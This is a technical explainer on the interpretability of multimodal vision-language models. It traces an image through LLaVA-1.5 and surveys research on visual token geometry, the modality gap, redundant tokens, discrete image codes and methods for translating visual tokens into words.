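# Why multimodal models are harder to interpret than text-only models

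## What is a multimodal model, and what do interpretability tools for text assume?

A multimodal model is a neural network that processes more than one kind of data, most often text together with images or sound. The most common type is the vision-language model, which takes a picture and a written request and generates text, such as a caption or an answer to a question about the picture. Like text-only language models, most of these systems are transformers. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network updates.

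Interpretability research tries to explain what those numbers do. Researchers built most of the current tools on text-only models, where anyone can read the input. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes a substantial gap between that research and the work on multimodal models, which has lagged. Part of the gap probably exists only because fewer people have worked on multimodal models. But pictures and sounds also enter a model in a different form from words, so a method that works on text may fail on them, or may seem to work but give misleading results. The easiest way to find where this could happen is to follow one image through one model.

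### One image and one question in LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model that is small and old by the standards of late 2026. It is attractive for interpretability because its design is simple. It has three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behavior to its training regime and little to its architecture. The version followed here, LLaVA-1.5-7B, is named for its language model's roughly seven billion parameters.

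In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a man, and the user asks for the color of his shirt in a single word or phrase. The correct answer is "Yellow."

The software first resizes the picture to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a grid of 24 by 24, or 576 patches. One patch might cover part of a sleeve.

The patches go into the vision encoder, which comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, adds information about its place in the grid, and runs all the vectors through 24 layers in which every patch can exchange information with every other. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that the output is 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Each patch still has one vector, but the vector for the sleeve may now carry information about the man, the background or the picture as a whole.

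Next comes the connector. The language model cannot take vectors of 1,024 numbers, because its own word vectors are longer: 4,096 numbers in the 7B version and 5,120 in the 13B version. The connector is a small network of two layers that converts each vector separately. If $z_i$ is the encoder's output for patch $i$, the visual token is

$$h_i = W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2,$$

where the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ hold the connector's trained parameters and GELU is a fixed, smooth, nonlinear function. The connector does not mix patches. Any mixing has already happened in the vision encoder, or will happen later in the language model.

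The 576 visual tokens go into a single sequence with the text tokens, after a standard opening text and before the user's question. Text tokens get their vectors more simply, by lookup in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. The language model then processes the whole sequence through its layers, as *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes. That model is Vicuna-7B, a 32-layer chat model fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 2. If the question is twenty tokens long, the image takes up nearly thirty times as many positions as the question.

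Each position in the sequence, visual or verbal, has its own running vector, the residual stream. A layer never replaces this vector. It computes something and adds the result:

$$x_i^{\ell+1} = x_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{attention}_i + \mathrm{feedforward}_i.$$

The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Only attention moves information between positions. For each position $i$, an attention head (a layer has several, each with its own parameters) computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at the positions it may read from, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and returns a weighted average of the values:

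$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j,$$

with $d$ the length of the query and key vectors. A linear map then converts the heads' outputs $o_i$ into the term that the layer adds to the residual stream. When people speak of "the attention" from a word to a patch, they mean the number $a_{ij}$.

The condition $j \le i$ means that a position in the language model can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Because the image comes before the question, the question cannot affect the vectors at the image positions. Those vectors are the same whether the user asks about the shirt or the weather, so the model has to pick out the shirt at the text positions. (The developers of the first LLaVA randomly placed the image before or after the question during training, so this follows from the order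 of the prompt, not the model's design.) The vision encoder has no such restriction, so a vision-language model contains two kinds of attention.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an output matrix to get a score for each of about 32,000 vocabulary entries. It picks the next token from these scores, appends it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete.

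*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the first LLaVA's parts were trained to work together in two stages. LLaVA-1.5 keeps both stages. In the first, only the connector learns, while the vision encoder and the language model stay frozen. In the second, the connector and the language model learn together, and the vision encoder stays frozen. LLaVA-1.5 uses 558,000 image-caption pairs for the first stage and 665,000 examples of instructions and answers for the second. Liu and colleagues liken the first stage to training a visual tokenizer that suits the frozen language model. The comparison is apt but limited, because the training objective rewards the model for making the right caption or answer probable and does not require a visual token to resemble the vector of any particular word.

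The model that answered "Yellow" in the shirt example had been through only the first stage of training. None of its language model's parameters had been adjusted on images, but the color of the shirt was still available to the language model.

### Other ways to join images to text

LLaVA-1.5 belongs to a family of models that place visual tokens in the text sequence. The connector varies within this family. The first LLaVA used a single matrix, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP use a Q-Former, a small transformer that condenses the encoder's output into fewer vectors. These vectors are harder to interpret because each one may draw on the whole picture and no longer corresponds to one patch. *LLaVA Steering* (2024) reports that newer model series have largely dropped the Q-Former because it trains inefficiently and tends to lose visual detail.

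Higher resolution also complicates the grid. The LLaVA-1.5-HD variant cuts a large image into tiles, encodes each tile separately, and adds the features of a shrunken copy of the whole picture. The man's sleeve then appears at least twice in the sequence, once in a tile and once in the small copy, so anyone who wants to remove it from the model's input has to find both.

A second family of models uses cross-attention to bring in image information, rather than placing the image in the text sequence. Flamingo, a 2022 model from DeepMind, has extra cross-attention layers between the layers of its language model. In these layers, the queries come from the text positions, and the keys and values come from the image vectors. A learned gate scales the result before the layer adds it to the text's residual stream. The original BLIP also belongs to this family, unlike its successor BLIP-2.

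Both families compute attention weights with the same formula, but the weights mean different things. In LLaVA, image patches and words share one set of weights that sums to one, so the share of attention that a word gives to the image can range from none to nearly all. In a cross-attention layer, the weights cover only image vectors and always sum to one, however little the image contributes. The image vectors in a cross-attention model also have no residual stream in the language model, so methods that read visual tokens layer by layer can't be applied there. Findings differ between designs too, so a result from one is weak evidence about another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models*, a review in ICLR Blogposts, describes a comparison by Golovanevsky and colleagues in which LLaVA had no attention heads that dealt only with text and BLIP had none that dealt only with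 vision.

Developers train the third family, native multimodal models, on several kinds of data from the start, whereas LLaVA's developers attached an encoder to a finished language model. Some native models take continuous vectors, as LLaVA does. Others, such as Meta's Chameleon, first convert an image into discrete codes. A separate network represents each region of the image by the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of a few thousand vectors. This gives images a finite vocabulary, like text, although nobody designed the codes to mean anything. Models that use discrete codes could help researchers separate the effect of continuous inputs from the effect of images themselves. However, Lin and colleagues excluded unified models that both understand and generate images from their 2025 survey because they knew of no mechanistic studies of them.

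### Present, readable, used

Researchers use "interpretability" to describe several aims. The strictest is mechanistic interpretability, which the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand, with the goal of a causal account. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) adds that this understanding should serve concrete scientific and engineering goals. Researchers who use probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, usually have the more modest aim of finding out what information the vectors hold and in which layers.

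Much of the confusion in this literature comes from mixing up three claims. To define them, let $h$ be an internal vector, such as the residual stream at the sleeve's position in layer 10, and let $y$ be the shirt's color.

- The color is *present* in $h$ if some function, however complicated, recovers $y$ from $h$.

- It is *readable* if a function from a restricted and simple family recovers it. A linear probe, which computes $w \cdot h + b$, is the usual choice. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to $h$, is a stricter one.

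- It is *used* if changing what $h$ encodes about the color, and nothing else, changes the model's answer.

The first claim is easy to satisfy because the pixels already determine the color, and that information stays in every later set of vectors until some layer discards it, whether or not the model has done anything with it. This is why researchers prefer simple probes. A large network trained on top of $h$ might compute the color itself, and we would then learn little about $h$ from its success.

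Whether information can be read from a model depends on the tool used. ICLR Blogposts notes that low accuracy from a probe can mean either that a property is missing or that it is tangled up with others. High accuracy establishes a correlation, but the model may still ignore the information when it answers. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, by replacing internal vectors (activation patching) or blocking attention between chosen positions (attention knockout), and check whether the answer changes. A model may well also use information that no current tool can read, and researchers who rely only on reading tools will miss it.

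Interventions also have a weakness, because in practice it is hard to change one property of a vector without changing others. Whether this is possible at all depends largely on the input.

### What the text tools take for granted

Interpretability methods for text models rely on five properties that text has by default, so people who use these methods rarely need to state them. We can rephrase each one as a question about images.

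1. Is there a finite list of possible inputs? Vicuna's vocabulary has some 32,000 entries, each with one fixed vector. A researcher can compare any vector at the input with all of them, and can express any output as scores over the same list. The connector in LLaVA can produce any of a continuum of vectors. What should one compare a visual token with?

2. Does a token mean something by itself? The word "yellow" has a rough meaning before the model has processed anything, which gives a starting point for describing what later layers add. Does a square of 14 by 14 pixels have one, after an encoder has already mixed it with 575 others?

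3. Can a researcher make a small, clean edit? In "the man wears a yellow shirt," one can swap "yellow" for "blue." The sentence stays grammatical, and in the simplest case every other token stays in its place, so the two runs line up position by position. What is the equivalent for a photograph, where a new shirt color alters dozens of patches, and where random noise may produce a picture unlike anything in the training data? Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the abstract of a talk, blames the scarcity of multimodal work on just this, the lack of effective ways to corrupt an image for causal analysis.

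4. Does attention show where information comes from? With text one can plot the weights and see, for instance, that a pronoun attends to a name. If a word attends strongly to a patch, has the model taken anything from what that patch depicts?

5. Can a person name an internal feature by looking at examples? For a text model, researchers collect the short passages on which a neuron, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, is most active, and look for what the passages share. Often that is a word or a topic, and so it already has a name. Would people agree in the same way about a page of photographs?

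None of these conveniences is perfect even for text. Many tokens are fragments that mean little alone. Lin and colleagues cite several studies of language models that warn against treating attention as an explanation, and the same doubt applies to any heat map of an image. So a poor result on an image has at least three possible explanations. The image may be the problem, the tool may rely on an assumption from text that researchers could drop or fix, or the tool may work no better on text, where readable inputs make its failures harder to notice.

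### The 2024 argument over separate methods

In March 2024, researchers began to openly dispute whether multimodal models need their own interpretability effort. Sonia Joseph, a doctoral researcher at Mila in Montreal, released Prisma, an open-source library that adapts a standard toolkit for language models to vision transformers and CLIP. In the accompanying post, *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, Joseph called work on other modalities crucial for safety. She argued that newly released models were multimodal, but research on anything other than language lacked the concepts, papers and community that language research had.

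Joseph answered "yes and no" when asking whether vision really differs from language. Both kinds of model are transformers, and many techniques carry over, but she listed several differences. A standard vision transformer attends in both directions, so it can be unclear which way information flows, and some techniques that depend on token order fail. It predicts one label for the whole image from a special summary token, whereas a language model predicts the next word at every position. It has no dictionary of inputs, and a yellow patch on a goldfinch might stand for "yellow," "wing," "goldfinch," "bird" or "animal." Patch size is an extra choice with no close parallel in text. Vision transformers also come in many varieties with different training objectives, which may produce different internal structure.

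In a model like LLaVA, only part of this list applies to the language model. Two-way attention and the summary token belong to the vision encoder. Once the visual tokens reach Vicuna, the language model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, and the model predicts words. But the visual tokens still have no dictionary there.

A commenter on Joseph's post objected to the word "crucial," arguing that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain, so the main obstacle was showing that it could work at all. The commenter compared this to fusion power, where the world will need plants in many countries but researchers don't necessarily need to study building them in many countries now. The commenter agreed that researchers should check whether other modalities bring additional obstacles, but saw little reason to expect that the key methods would solve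 the problem for language and fail for images. The commenter still thought that working in a variety of domains was a reasonable way to spread research bets.

Joseph replied that she mostly agreed, and that the point might change how she presented the project. She still had a more speculative intuition that language may be the special case. People have already divided the world into words, so a researcher who studies a text model starts with a set of human concepts. Images don't come with such a set, so methods that work on them might be more general. Another commenter had similarly argued that researchers are tempted to look only for concepts they can already name, because language seems transparent. This commenter also thought image models had practical advantages, because they are much smaller than language models of comparable ability and because the correct output is known exactly for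 some of them, such as networks that reconstruct their input.

The skeptic and Joseph disagree mainly about whether the listed differences are what holds the field back. The skeptic did not deny any of the differences, and Joseph did not claim that text methods fail wholesale; Prisma ports them. The question is partly empirical, and later work gives some support to each side. In a follow-up post the same year, *Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, Joseph described three groups of methods. One of them, circuit tracing, comes straight from language research. Another uses the space that CLIP shares between images and text to attach written labels to parts of a vision encoder, and she noted that classical work on language models makes little use of anything like it. This second group is a fair but limited answer to the skeptic's question, because it needs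 a model trained to match images with text, or an extra trained component that maps other models into such a space.

A year later, Lin and colleagues took a position between these two. They found that methods from language models extend to multimodal ones "with moderate adjustments," particularly where one can treat visual and textual inputs alike, but that describing visual embeddings in human terms requires new methods. That condition matters because LLaVA's language model applies the same operations to visual tokens and words but receives their vectors from different sources. A word's vector comes from a table of 32,000 rows, while a visual token's comes from an encoder and a connector that can produce vectors unlike any row in the table.

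## What makes a visual token different from a word token?

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, every position in the sequence has a vector of 4,096 numbers, whether the position belongs to an image patch or to the word "yellow." So although people often describe visual tokens as high-dimensional and continuous, high dimension does not set them apart from word tokens.

Continuity better explains how visual tokens differ from word tokens. Words enter the model by table lookup, and *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that the integer a tokenizer assigns to each piece of text is only an address in that table. Entry 7193 is no closer in meaning to entry 7194 than to entry 20. The word "bank" starts from the same row whether it appears near "loan" or "river", and later layers represent the two uses differently.

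After the first layer, word vectors are as continuous as any others. They differ from visual tokens at the input, where each word starts as one of the table's 32,000 rows, which 15 bits are enough to specify. LLaVA's connector instead computes each visual token from 1,024 numbers, so the token can be any point on a curved surface of at most 1,024 dimensions inside the 4,096-dimensional space.

Even digital images are only loosely "continuous", because their pixels are discrete, as Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* A patch of 14 by 14 pixels, with three color channels of eight bits each, takes 4,704 bits, which allows $2^{4704}$ different patches. This is formally a finite vocabulary, but for interpretability it matters whether the list is short enough for people to go through. Vicuna's table is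 short enough, and people know what most of its entries mean, but nobody could go through $2^{4704}$ patches.

### Counting tokens and numbers

LLaVA represents each image as 576 visual tokens of 4,096 numbers each, or 2,359,296 numbers in total. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (Kitano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding counts for two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3.

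| Model | Patches per token | Visual tokens per image | Numbers per token | Numbers per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1 | 576 | 4,096 | 2.36 million |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4 | 265 on average | 4,096 | 1.09 million |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 256 | 2,560 | 0.66 million |

These totals are a poor measure of how much there is to interpret. LLaVA's input picture has only 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 pixel values. The model turns these into seven times as many numbers, but they cannot hold any information about the picture that the pixels did not. Text expands far more, since twenty integers determine all 81,920 numbers that represent a twenty-token question.

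Gemma 3 goes the other way and compresses. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, describe the steps: the encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches, and then pools the results into 256 tokens. Each token therefore stands for a block of 4 by 4 patches, which covers 56 by 56 pixels. The pooling takes an average,

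$$p = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16} z_i,$$

and many different sets of sixteen vectors have the same average. If two vectors in the block trade places, the token doesn't change at all. A Gemma token still has a place in a coarse grid of 16 by 16, but its position can't show where inside its block something was. That information survives only if the encoder has already written it into the vectors.

In their work on Gemma, Yang and colleagues found that feature activations on image tokens "remain opaque," whereas activations on text tokens were easy to read. A text token's place in the input is already known, but they had to estimate which parts of the picture had fed into each image token by multiplying together the attention matrices of the encoder's last layers.

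### More than a description of a patch

LLaVA does no pooling, so each of its visual tokens starts from one image patch. But the encoder mixes information across patches, so a token doesn't necessarily describe the patch it started from. Researchers disagree about whether a few tokens with unusually long vectors hold information about the whole image.

A token can also hold several kinds of information at once. Kitano and colleagues looked for these kinds with independent component analysis, a method that finds directions along which a set of vectors varies in statistically independent ways. They gave the three models 740 photographs without any question, collected the vectors at the visual positions after every layer, and inspected the 100 tokens that scored highest on each direction. Some directions corresponded to an object category, such as broccoli or zebra, and others to a region of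 the picture, such as the upper left. A few seemed to correspond to a color, though the evidence for color is a set of examples and not a count. Every token has a score on every direction, so one token can score high on "zebra," "upper left" and "black" at once.

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single visual token can encode several attributes. They drew an object or a few characters small enough to fit inside one patch and asked the model what it was, what color it had and how many there were. The model recognized the object in only six of the 30 object images, but for five of those six it also got the color and count right. They conclude that one token contains several attributes and that the language model can read them separately.

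Six objects is a small sample. The design also confines the object to one patch, but this doesn't guarantee that information about it stays in one token, because the encoder may have copied some to the surrounding positions. The color results suggest that the surroundings matter. When a character and its background had different colors, the wrong answers tended to match the background color. In one case the model correctly called a digit green, still answered "green" after the researchers recolored the digit blue, and changed its answer only when they changed the color around it.

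In the example of the man in the yellow shirt, a researcher who reads "yellow" from the sleeve's token therefore can't yet conclude that the sleeve is yellow. Deleting that token also may not remove the sleeve's color from the model.

### Narrow cones and the modality gap

Since a visual token has no address, the obvious way to identify it is to ask which known vectors it resembles. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

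$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions almost always have a cosine near 0. One might therefore take 0.5 as a sign of close resemblance, but for the outputs of neural networks it often isn't.

In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 5,000 outputs from each of three trained networks and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs within each network. The average was 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.51 for its text encoder and 0.56 for an image classifier, although most of the pairs were unrelated. Even the lowest cosine was above zero. The vectors occupy a narrow cone, a small part of the available directions.

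If we scale all vectors to length 1 and write each as a shared mean plus a remainder, $x_i = \mu + r_i$, the average cosine over all pairs is $\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. With an average of 0.47, nearly half of the squared length of a typical vector comes from a component that every picture shares. A cosine of 0.5 between two pictures is therefore close to the average for any pair.

A second problem is the modality gap, the separation between image vectors and text vectors. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each encoder's vectors occupy a narrow cone, and the two cones point in different directions. Liang and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1, measured the distance between the mean image vector and the mean text vector, and got 0.82 for CLIP. An image and its caption therefore sit in separate regions, even though CLIP is trained to bring them together.

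The cause of the modality gap is unsettled, but several proposed explanations would apply to any two encoders trained contrastively on matched pairs, whatever they encode. Liang and colleagues found cones in untrained networks too. Pairs of outputs from a randomly initialized image network had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and different random starting weights gave different cones for the same inputs. They argue that the gap exists before training and that training on matched pairs preserves it. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes the gap more directly to training, because a gap still appeared in a simulation that removed the other suspected causes. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and biased training data.

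Could one simply subtract the gap? Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, studied this in CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 percent of the squared distance between the image and text means. If $\beta_x$ and $\beta_t$ are the components of two vectors along that direction, and $x_\perp$ and $t_\perp$ are what remains, then

$$x \cdot t = x_\perp \cdot t_\perp + \beta_x \beta_t .$$

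When someone searches a mixed collection of images and captions, the last term sorts the candidates by type before content. Deleting the direction improved the ranking in mixed collections by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it lowered recall by 0.071 in ordinary matching of images with captions, so no single correction suits every comparison. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) reports that shifting the means does not remove all of the mismatch. A cosine of 0.7 between two images also does not indicate the same degree of similarity as a cosine of 0.7 between two captions. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) compared how image models and text models rate the similarity of the same pairs of items, and found about three times as much disagreement as between two models of the same kind.

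The findings above concern models that match images with text. In a model like LLaVA, the connector does not necessarily move the visual tokens in among the words. In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) passed images, video, sound and text through a frozen Vicuna and found that the different kinds of input stayed in different narrow cones. Their main measure compares the average vector of one input with that of another. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to single tokens, which makes the cones look narrower, but they report similar patterns token by token.

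Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2026), in *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models*, compared individual tokens as they entered the language model. The average cosine similarity was 0.21 between tokens of the same modality and 0.02 between an image token and a caption token. A linear probe perfectly separated held-out image and caption tokens.

An average cosine similarity of 0.02 means that a typical visual token is almost at right angles to a typical word. Some word is always the nearest, and even a vector in a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.07 with the best match among 32,000 randomly placed rows of 4,096 numbers. The shared component of the visual tokens also raises the scores of the same words by the same amount, whatever the picture shows. Fan and colleagues found two groups of tokens that hardly differ from image to image, and whose nearest vocabulary entries were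 the fragments "igh" and "jav." A word's high rank among a token's nearest words is therefore weak evidence until one compares it with the same word's ranks for other pictures.

Cosine similarity also ignores length, and visual tokens tend to be much longer vectors than word tokens. Layers update a vector by adding to it, and the same addition rotates a long vector less than a short one. Shukor and Cord found that visual tokens change less from layer to layer than words do, as did Fan and colleagues. When Fan and colleagues multiplied LLaVA's visual tokens by 0.01, the early layers began to transform them much as they transform text, but the model's visual understanding got worse, so the language model evidently depends on their length.

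### How much of the image is redundant?

An image with hundreds of tokens contains fewer separate things to explain, because many of the tokens are similar. The same study by Fan and colleagues, from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt to measure how many of LLaVA's tokens matter. They grouped the tokens that the connector produced for 10,000 photographs, putting tokens together when their cosine similarity was above 0.9. In a typical image, the largest group contained about 30 percent of all tokens, more than the other groups combined. This group was also nearly identical across images, and its centers in different images had an average similarity above 0.98.

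One study sorted visual tokens into three kinds. "Sink" tokens are almost the same in every image and include those that attract a lot of attention. "Dead" tokens, a larger group, are also almost the same in every image but attract little attention. The remaining "alive" tokens, about 60 percent, carry the information specific to each image.

To test these labels, they removed tokens before the language model processed them and averaged the scores over four groups of benchmarks. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 52.7 with all its tokens, 52.8 without the sink tokens, and 53.7 without the dead tokens. When they removed as many randomly chosen alive tokens as there were dead ones, the score fell to 50.1.

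The comparison with alive tokens makes the result convincing, since it rules out the possibility that removing any 30 percent of the tokens would work as well. Almost all of the gain from removing dead tokens came from tasks in which the model has to locate an object, where the score rose from 54.0 to 57.7. Alive tokens make up 60 percent of the total, so removing 30 percent of all tokens from that group takes away half of it, yet this lowered the score by only 2.6 points. Alive tokens evidently repeat each other a good deal too, so someone who edits one of them may find the same information in a neighboring token.

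The figure of 40 percent sink and dead tokens is specific to the CLIP encoder. The larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, which uses the same encoder, has the same groups of tokens, but Fan and colleagues did not find them in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, which use other encoders. The percentage therefore can't be assumed to hold for current models, and this kind of redundancy isn't inherent to visual tokens.

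### Do discrete codes behave like words?

If visual tokens are hard to interpret because they don't come from a finite table, then giving images such a table should help. Models such as Chameleon, which represent images as discrete codes, can be used to test this.

In *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024), Chan, Corona and colleagues applied methods from linguistics to five systems that produce such codes, including Chameleon's, which has 8,192 of them. They wrote out each image as a row of codes and compared these rows with captions in natural languages. All five systems learn their codes by compressing images and then reconstructing the pixels.

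Word frequencies follow Zipf's law, meaning that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so a few words are very common. Chan and colleagues' measurements show that single image codes do not follow this law. Images use the codes fairly evenly, and only sequences of three or more codes come closer to it. Huffman coding, which saves space by giving short labels to common symbols, reduced the size of the text by 34.9 percent and that of the image codes by 2.9 percent. The average information per token was 10.7 bits for codes and 8.9 bits for words. Chan and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that visual languages follow Zipf's law, and *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites them for that claim.

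Some of this follows from how people build codebooks. Developers regard unused entries as a fault, and a codebook with a few dominant entries would carry less information per code. Chan and colleagues also found that nearly all single codes appear within the first 100 images, but we should expect codes to appear sooner than words because an image contains hundreds of codes and a caption contains only a dozen or so words.

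A more telling test of meaning measured how well a code predicts the labels people had given to whole objects, parts and smaller sub-parts in photographs. For parts, the most likely label was right only 4 to 7 percent of the time, depending on the system, and for wholes and sub-parts it was right even less often. The claim that codes mostly represent object parts is based on this test, but the test shows only that codes predict part labels less poorly than the other two kinds.

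Image codes also have little grammar. A grammar learned from English captions was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely ones. For image codes, the figure was 672. Part of this difference comes from the method, because writing an image out row by row separates vertically adjacent patches.

Later researchers mostly agree that single codes are the wrong unit to interpret. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recover an image's category from its codes. It picked the right category out of 1,000 53 percent of the time, so the codes together contain a lot of information about the object. But the codes that appear most often in pictures of dogs, for example, frequently depict background, and the researchers had to search for combinations of codes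 to represent a concept.

How the codes are learned seems to matter more than whether they are discrete. In *Heptapod* (2025), codes trained to reconstruct pixels mainly resemble their neighbors in the picture, while codes made by clustering a vision model's features link distant regions with similar content. *OpenGaFF* (2026), which concerns models of three-dimensional scenes, compares two codebooks trained in different ways. Each entry responds to several objects in one codebook and to a single object in the other. Its evidence is a few heat maps of one scene, but it suggests that cleaner units are possible.

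Better performance can require visual codes that are harder to interpret. Zou and colleagues gave a small language model the same image features in different forms and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The model scored 51.2 with one code per patch, chosen from a list of 16,384, and 65.3 with sixteen codes per patch, each from its own list of the same size. It scored 64.6 with the original continuous features. Discrete codes can therefore match continuous vectors, but sixteen codes of 14 bits allow $2^{224}$ combinations per patch. A researcher could inspect all 262,144 entries in the sixteen lists and still not know what the combinations mean.

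Like visual tokens, learned codes for text can lack fixed meanings, even when the codes are discrete. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) describes a model that compresses ordinary sentences into learned codes from a finite list. The same code can decode to different text in different contexts, and one sentence can have several valid encodings. Words have fairly stable meanings because people use them to communicate, a constraint that doesn't apply to codes a network learns for itself.

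## Can visual tokens be translated into words?

A visual token has no row in the vocabulary table, but researchers can still ask which words it most resembles. Most attempts follow one procedure, which Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, set out in three steps. Take an internal vector $h$ from a visual position, and a list of reference vectors $r_1, \dots, r_n$ that each come with a written description. Compute a score for every reference,

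$$s_j = f(h, r_j).$$

Each method then returns the descriptions of the few highest-scoring references, usually five. The methods differ only in their references and in the function $f$.

### Three lists to compare with

The embedding lens uses the table through which words enter the model. If $e_j$ is the row for vocabulary entry $j$, the score is the cosine similarity

$$s_j = \cos(h, e_j).$$

Fan and colleagues chose this method because they can apply it to a token before the language model processes it. Any meaning they find at that stage must come from the vision encoder and the connector.

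The logit lens uses the matrix through which words leave the model. If $u_j$ is the row of the output matrix for entry $j$, then

$$s_j = u_j \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h), \qquad p_j = \frac{\exp(s_j)}{\sum_m \exp(s_m)},$$

where norm is the model's final rescaling step, which some papers leave out. The idea comes from a 2020 post about text models by a writer called nostalgebraist. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a vector from the middle of the model may already be partly legible in the terms of the last layer. ICLR Blogposts calls the method brittle because this may not hold at every layer.

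LatentLens compares $h$ with vectors that the language model itself produces while it reads sentences. Krojer and colleagues ran each language model on a large set of captions and stored the vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 examples of each vocabulary entry. If $r_{j,t}^{(m)}$ is the vector of word $t$ in caption $j$ after layer $m$, the score is

$$s_{j,t,m} = \cos\!\big(h,\, r_{j,t}^{(m)}\big).$$

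The layer $m$ can differ from the layer that $h$ comes from. Because the model processes text from left to right, the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" can also carry information about the tower and the gold. A match therefore comes with a phrase, rather than only a vocabulary entry that may be a fragment of a word.

Krojer and colleagues print the output of all three methods for 20 randomly chosen patches. One patch comes from a model that joins CLIP to the language model OLMo, and $h$ is the patch's vector at layer 16. The embedding lens takes the cosine of $h$ with every row of the input table, and the top three entries are "him," "men" and "Boys." The logit lens multiplies $h$ by the output matrix and returns "minority," "mostly" and the fragment "oya." LatentLens returns "man with balding head standing near cart," "older man sitting on wooden bench" and a caption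 about diners, matched at the word "whom" in "four of whom." The word "whom" means little on its own, but its vector contains information about the people mentioned before it.

The methods don't always agree this well. For a patch from a model that joins the DINOv2 encoder to Llama 3, LatentLens returned captions about a tan blazer, a grey coat and a ski jacket, while the two older methods returned programming terms such as "Drawable" and "classpath." LatentLens can fail too. For one patch, its three captions had little in common, and two were asides containing the word "though."

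### How many tokens have a readable match?

Krojer and colleagues compared the methods on the same 15 models. They built nine by joining each of three language models (OLMo, Llama 3 and Qwen2) to each of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). For these nine, they trained only the connector, so the language model never adapted to images. The other six were existing models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B. The captions for LatentLens were 2.99 million short descriptions of image regions from the Visual Genome dataset.

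GPT-5 acted as the judge. It saw the picture, with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbors, and the five best words from one method. A token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something in the box, expressed a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture. The researchers labeled 1,020 cases themselves to check the judge, and it matched the human majority in 84.4 percent of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is

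$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. It came to 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about half of the cases.

Across all 15 models and all layers, the judge found an average of 68 percent of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32 percent with the embedding lens and 24 percent with the logit lens. Results from the older methods also varied much more between models. With the embedding lens, 34 to 62 percent of tokens were interpretable in the OLMo models, but less than 20 percent were in the Qwen2 models. Someone who had tried it only on Qwen2 would have concluded that most visual tokens can't be interpreted at the input.

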